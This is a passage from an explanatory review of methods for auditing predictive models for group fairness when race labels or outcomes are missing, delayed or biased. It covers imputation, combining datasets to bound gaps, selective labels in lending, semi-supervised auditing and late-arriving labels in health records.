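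Tomar recommends that audits disclose nine things. An audit should list its candidate models, its selection rule and any candidates that make identical predictions. It should also report how much the result varies between reruns with complete labels, how many labels are available and who lacks them. Finally, it should report gaps for combinations of race and sex, accuracy in the worst-off subgroup, and which subgroup that is. These last three matter because a gap can shrink when the model gets worse for everyone. In Tomar's tests, setting separate cut-offs for each group narrowed gaps but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst-off subgroup.

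### Guessing a person's group

An auditor can try to impute missing group labels. In *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, Li, Mosaddegh and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on the records of children treated for staphylococcal infections in Atlanta. Race was missing for 3.7% of the 5,309 children and ethnicity for 30.3%. The methods used age, sex, insurance and data about each child's neighbourhood.

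For ethnicity, the methods were 87% to 91% accurate on 554 test children but identified only 16% to 33% of the Hispanic children. The published figures imply that about 55 of the test children were Hispanic, so labelling every child non-Hispanic would have been about 90% accurate. For race, overall accuracy was 74% to 84%, but no method identified even 10% of the children whose race was neither Black nor white.

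Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups. Suppose an imputation method labels 30% of the invented hospital's group B correctly and puts 2% of group A in group B, at the same rates whether or not the model flagged the patient. Among patients who died, 15 from group B and 2 from group A are labelled B, and their false negative rate is 38%. Another 98 from group A and 35 from group B are labelled A, and their rate is 25%. The measured gap is 12 percentage points, while the true gap is 20.

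An auditor can calculate the true rates if they know how often the method confuses the groups and if that confusion is unrelated to the model's errors. But Li and colleagues could measure the method's accuracy only for children whose ethnicity was recorded. Children without a recorded ethnicity lived in neighbourhoods that were on average 57% Black, compared with 35% for the rest, so accuracy may differ for them.

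### Combining two incomplete datasets

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, avoid guessing anyone's group. In their example, a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, while a census links occupation to ethnicity. The approval rate for an ethnic group $e$ is

$$P(\text{approved} \mid e) = \sum_{s,o} P(\text{approved} \mid s, o)\,P(s, o \mid e),$$

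where $s$ is savings and $o$ is occupation. The bank's model supplies the first factor, but neither dataset contains the second. The method searches through every joint distribution that agrees with both datasets and reports the range of gaps.

Suppose that 100 applicants share an occupation, the bank approves the 80 who have savings, and 40 of the 100 belong to group B according to the census. If all 20 applicants without savings are in group B, the bank approves 50% of group B and 100% of group A. If all 20 are in group A, it approves 100% of group B and 67% of group A. Group B's approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 50 points below group A's to 33 points above it. Assuming that savings and ethnicity are unrelated within an occupation would narrow this range to a gap of 0, but the data can't confirm the assumption.

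In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true gap, but it was 57 points wide on average. Such ranges can still be useful. In a test on the Adult income data, every possible ratio of selection rates between the sexes was below 0.8, which US regulators treat as a possible sign of discrimination.

The method needs two datasets that describe similar populations. Ramineni and colleagues tested the full search only with three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. They measured only selection rates. Measuring a false negative gap would also require the outcome, which the census doesn't contain.

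### Outcomes hidden by past decisions

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the problem also affects bail, because earlier bail decisions determine which defendants have the outcomes that a risk tool is meant to predict.

Suppose that 200 applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan. The bank's previous system approved 180 of them in group A and 100 in group B. A new model approves 90% of these previously approved applicants in each group, so its false negative rate appears to be 10% in both. But it approves only 40% of the applicants who would repay but whom the previous system rejected.

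| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved in the past | 180 | 100 |
| Of these, approved by the new model | 162 | 90 |
| Would repay, rejected in the past | 20 | 100 |
| Of these, approved by the new model | 8 | 40 |
| Measured false negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| True false negative rate | 15% | 35% |

The audit reports no gap when the real one is 20 points. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) proved that more data doesn't fix this. The auditor estimates the error rate among approved applicants. This differs from the rate among all applicants whenever past approvals and the new model's predictions are related among people with the same group and outcome. They almost always are, because both usually depend on income and credit history.

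In an experiment on COMPAS with rows missing from the training data, an algorithm designed to equalise false negative rates left a gap of 0.6 points on the training data and 9.9 points on the test data.

What the auditor can recover depends on how the past decisions were made:

- If the bank kept rejected applications, the auditor can calculate selection rates directly because they require no outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. If the bank discarded them, even selection rates are biased.
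- If an algorithm made the decisions using only recorded features, people with the same features and group have the same chance of repaying whether or not the bank approved them. The auditor can learn that chance from approved applicants and apply it to rejected ones.
- If people made the decisions, they may have used information that nobody recorded. A judge, for example, can see whether a defendant's family came to court. If that information also predicts the outcome directly, the auditor can't recover the outcome probabilities from the data.

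The method for automated decisions also requires that some applicants of every type were approved. If the old system rejected everyone below a fixed score, there are no data on how those people would have repaid, so any prediction for them is an extrapolation. An auditor who is unwilling to extrapolate can only compute worst-case bounds like those for missing inputs. A lender could avoid the problem by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject, though it would have to accept some extra defaults.

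An audit should cover the population that the model will score, as *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) argues. For a lender, that means all applicants rather than past borrowers.

### Checking a random sample of outcomes

Sometimes outcomes are missing only because finding them takes work. Reading one hospital discharge summary to decide whether a patient has depression can take up to 10 minutes. An auditor can check a random sample, which makes the remaining outcomes missing completely at random (MCAR) by design.

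Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use the unchecked records to make such an audit more precise. Within each group, their method works as follows:

1. Use the checked records to fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the model's score, its decision and other recorded variables.
2. Use the regression to estimate each unchecked person's probability of having the outcome, $\hat m_i$.
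3. Let $D_i$ be 1 if the model flagged person $i$ and 0 otherwise. Estimate sensitivity as

$$\frac{\sum_i D_i\,\hat m_i}{\sum_i \hat m_i}.$$

Suppose the auditor checks 100 people from one group. The model flagged 20 of them, of whom 12 have depression, and 4 of the other 80 also have it. Sensitivity in this sample is 12 of 16, or 75%. But the model flagged 250 of 1,000 unchecked people in the group, a larger share than in the sample. Applying the sample's depression rates of 60% and 5% gives 150 cases among the flagged people and 37.5 among the others, so the improved estimate of sensitivity is 150 of 187.5, or 80%. This estimate is better because it uses a much more precise measure of how often the model flags people.

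The estimate remains valid in large samples even if the regression has the wrong form, as long as it includes the model's score and decision. Including them forces the predicted number of cases to match the actual number among both flagged and unflagged people in the checked sample. In one simulation, 95% confidence intervals from an older method without this protection contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 checked records and less than 40% with 1,000. Coverage fell because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

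Gao and Gronsbell audited a depression classifier on MIMIC-III, with 872 checked and 28,766 unchecked patients. Their method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by at least 43.5% compared with using the checked records alone. Neither the false negative gap nor the false positive gap between white and non-white patients was statistically significant.

The method doesn't solve the bank's problem, because approved borrowers aren't a random sample of applicants. If the chance of having a known outcome depends only on recorded data, the auditor also needs weights like those for complete-case audits.

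### Outcomes that reflect unequal treatment

An outcome can be present in every record and still be misleading. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which surgical patients will keep taking opioids. The data covered 24,040 patients in Michigan, fewer than 5% of them Black. The model's AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients, although studies of small minority groups usually find the opposite.

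AUC can be higher in a group simply because its members differ more in risk. Suppose a model predicts every patient's risk exactly. In group A, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have 30%. In group B, half have 2% and half have 38%. The average risk is 20% in both groups, but the AUC is 0.66 in group A and 0.78 in group B.

To test this explanation, Ladhania and colleagues matched each Black patient with one or two white patients who had similar recorded characteristics, including age, pain and other illnesses. The AUC for the matched white patients was 0.88 or 0.89, and the difference from Black patients was no longer statistically significant. But the difference fell only from about 0.07 to about 0.04, and matching left far fewer white patients, which makes any difference harder to detect. A second opioid model had an AUC of 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for white patients, a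 difference that wasn't significant even before matching.

Ladhania and colleagues interpret the results as consistent with upstream bias, which enters the data before anyone trains a model, for example through unequal access to care. They don't consider this proven, and they can't rule out errors in the outcome the model predicts, which is whether patients continued to fill opioid prescriptions. Earlier research found that Black patients have less access to opioids, so a Black patient and a white patient with the same need could have different recorded outcomes. A model that predicts prescriptions accurately would score well in an audit but still reproduce the difference in access.

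Matching can show how performance compares among patients with similar records, but it can't recover performance on the outcome that matters. For that, the auditor needs a separate outcome measure that is equally accurate in both groups, at least for a random sample of patients.

### Labels that arrive late

Some group labels are missing at the time of an audit but recorded later. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) used time-stamped records from more than 1,000 US primary care practices to compare an auditor's likely findings at the time with the same patients' later records. Of 5.3 million adults whose race eventually reached the database, 73.6% had some delay, and more than half had a delay of at least 60 days. The dates show when the database received the information, so part of the delay may come from data transfer rather than from patients or staff.

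Gosciak and colleagues' main test covered 1.78 million patients in the first quarter of 2018. Right after the quarter ended, the database had race for only 59% of them. The researchers calculated how common six diagnoses and procedures were in each racial group, first with these early labels and then with the late ones added. The health data stayed the same, so any change came from the late labels. The table shows how many percentage points too low the early figures were, and the average error in the differences between groups.

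| Measure | Black | Hispanic | White | Average error in group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| High blood pressure | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Depression | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Depression screening | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Electrocardiogram | 4.5 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Blood sugar test (HbA1c) | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 1.3 |

The early figures were nearly always too low because patients with late labels were older, visited more often and had more health problems. Differences between groups were more accurate than the figures for each group, since errors in the same direction partly cancel. The early figures for blood sugar tests, for example, were about 5 points too low for both Black and white patients, so the difference between them hardly changed.

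Errors were often larger in smaller areas. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the later data showed a gap of more than 5 points. In individual practices, 13% of the early figures were wrong by more than 10 points.

Imputing race from names and addresses distinguished Hispanic patients from others well (AUC 0.94), but American Indian and Alaska Native patients much less well (0.68). It made estimates for each group more accurate on average for all six measures, but significantly improved estimates of the differences between groups for only three.

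These are gaps in health and care, not in a model's errors, and Gosciak and colleagues leave the effect on model audits to future work. Model audits would have the same problem if the model's error rate differed between patients whose group labels are recorded early and those whose labels are recorded late. Outcomes can also be late. The opioid model's outcome takes 180 days to observe, so an auditor who counts everyone without a recorded outcome as a non-user would misclassify some of the patients who had surgery in the past six months.

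Waiting recovers the true gap among people whose labels eventually arrive, but it doesn't help with the roughly 900,000 patients the researchers excluded, mostly because the database lacked their race. An auditor who can't wait could assume that, within each group, people with early labels are like those with late ones, but that was false here. It is better to measure the difference in earlier cohorts whose labels have since arrived and correct the new figures by the same amount. This works only while the pattern of delays stays the same, and new record-keeping software at a practice could change that pattern suddenly.
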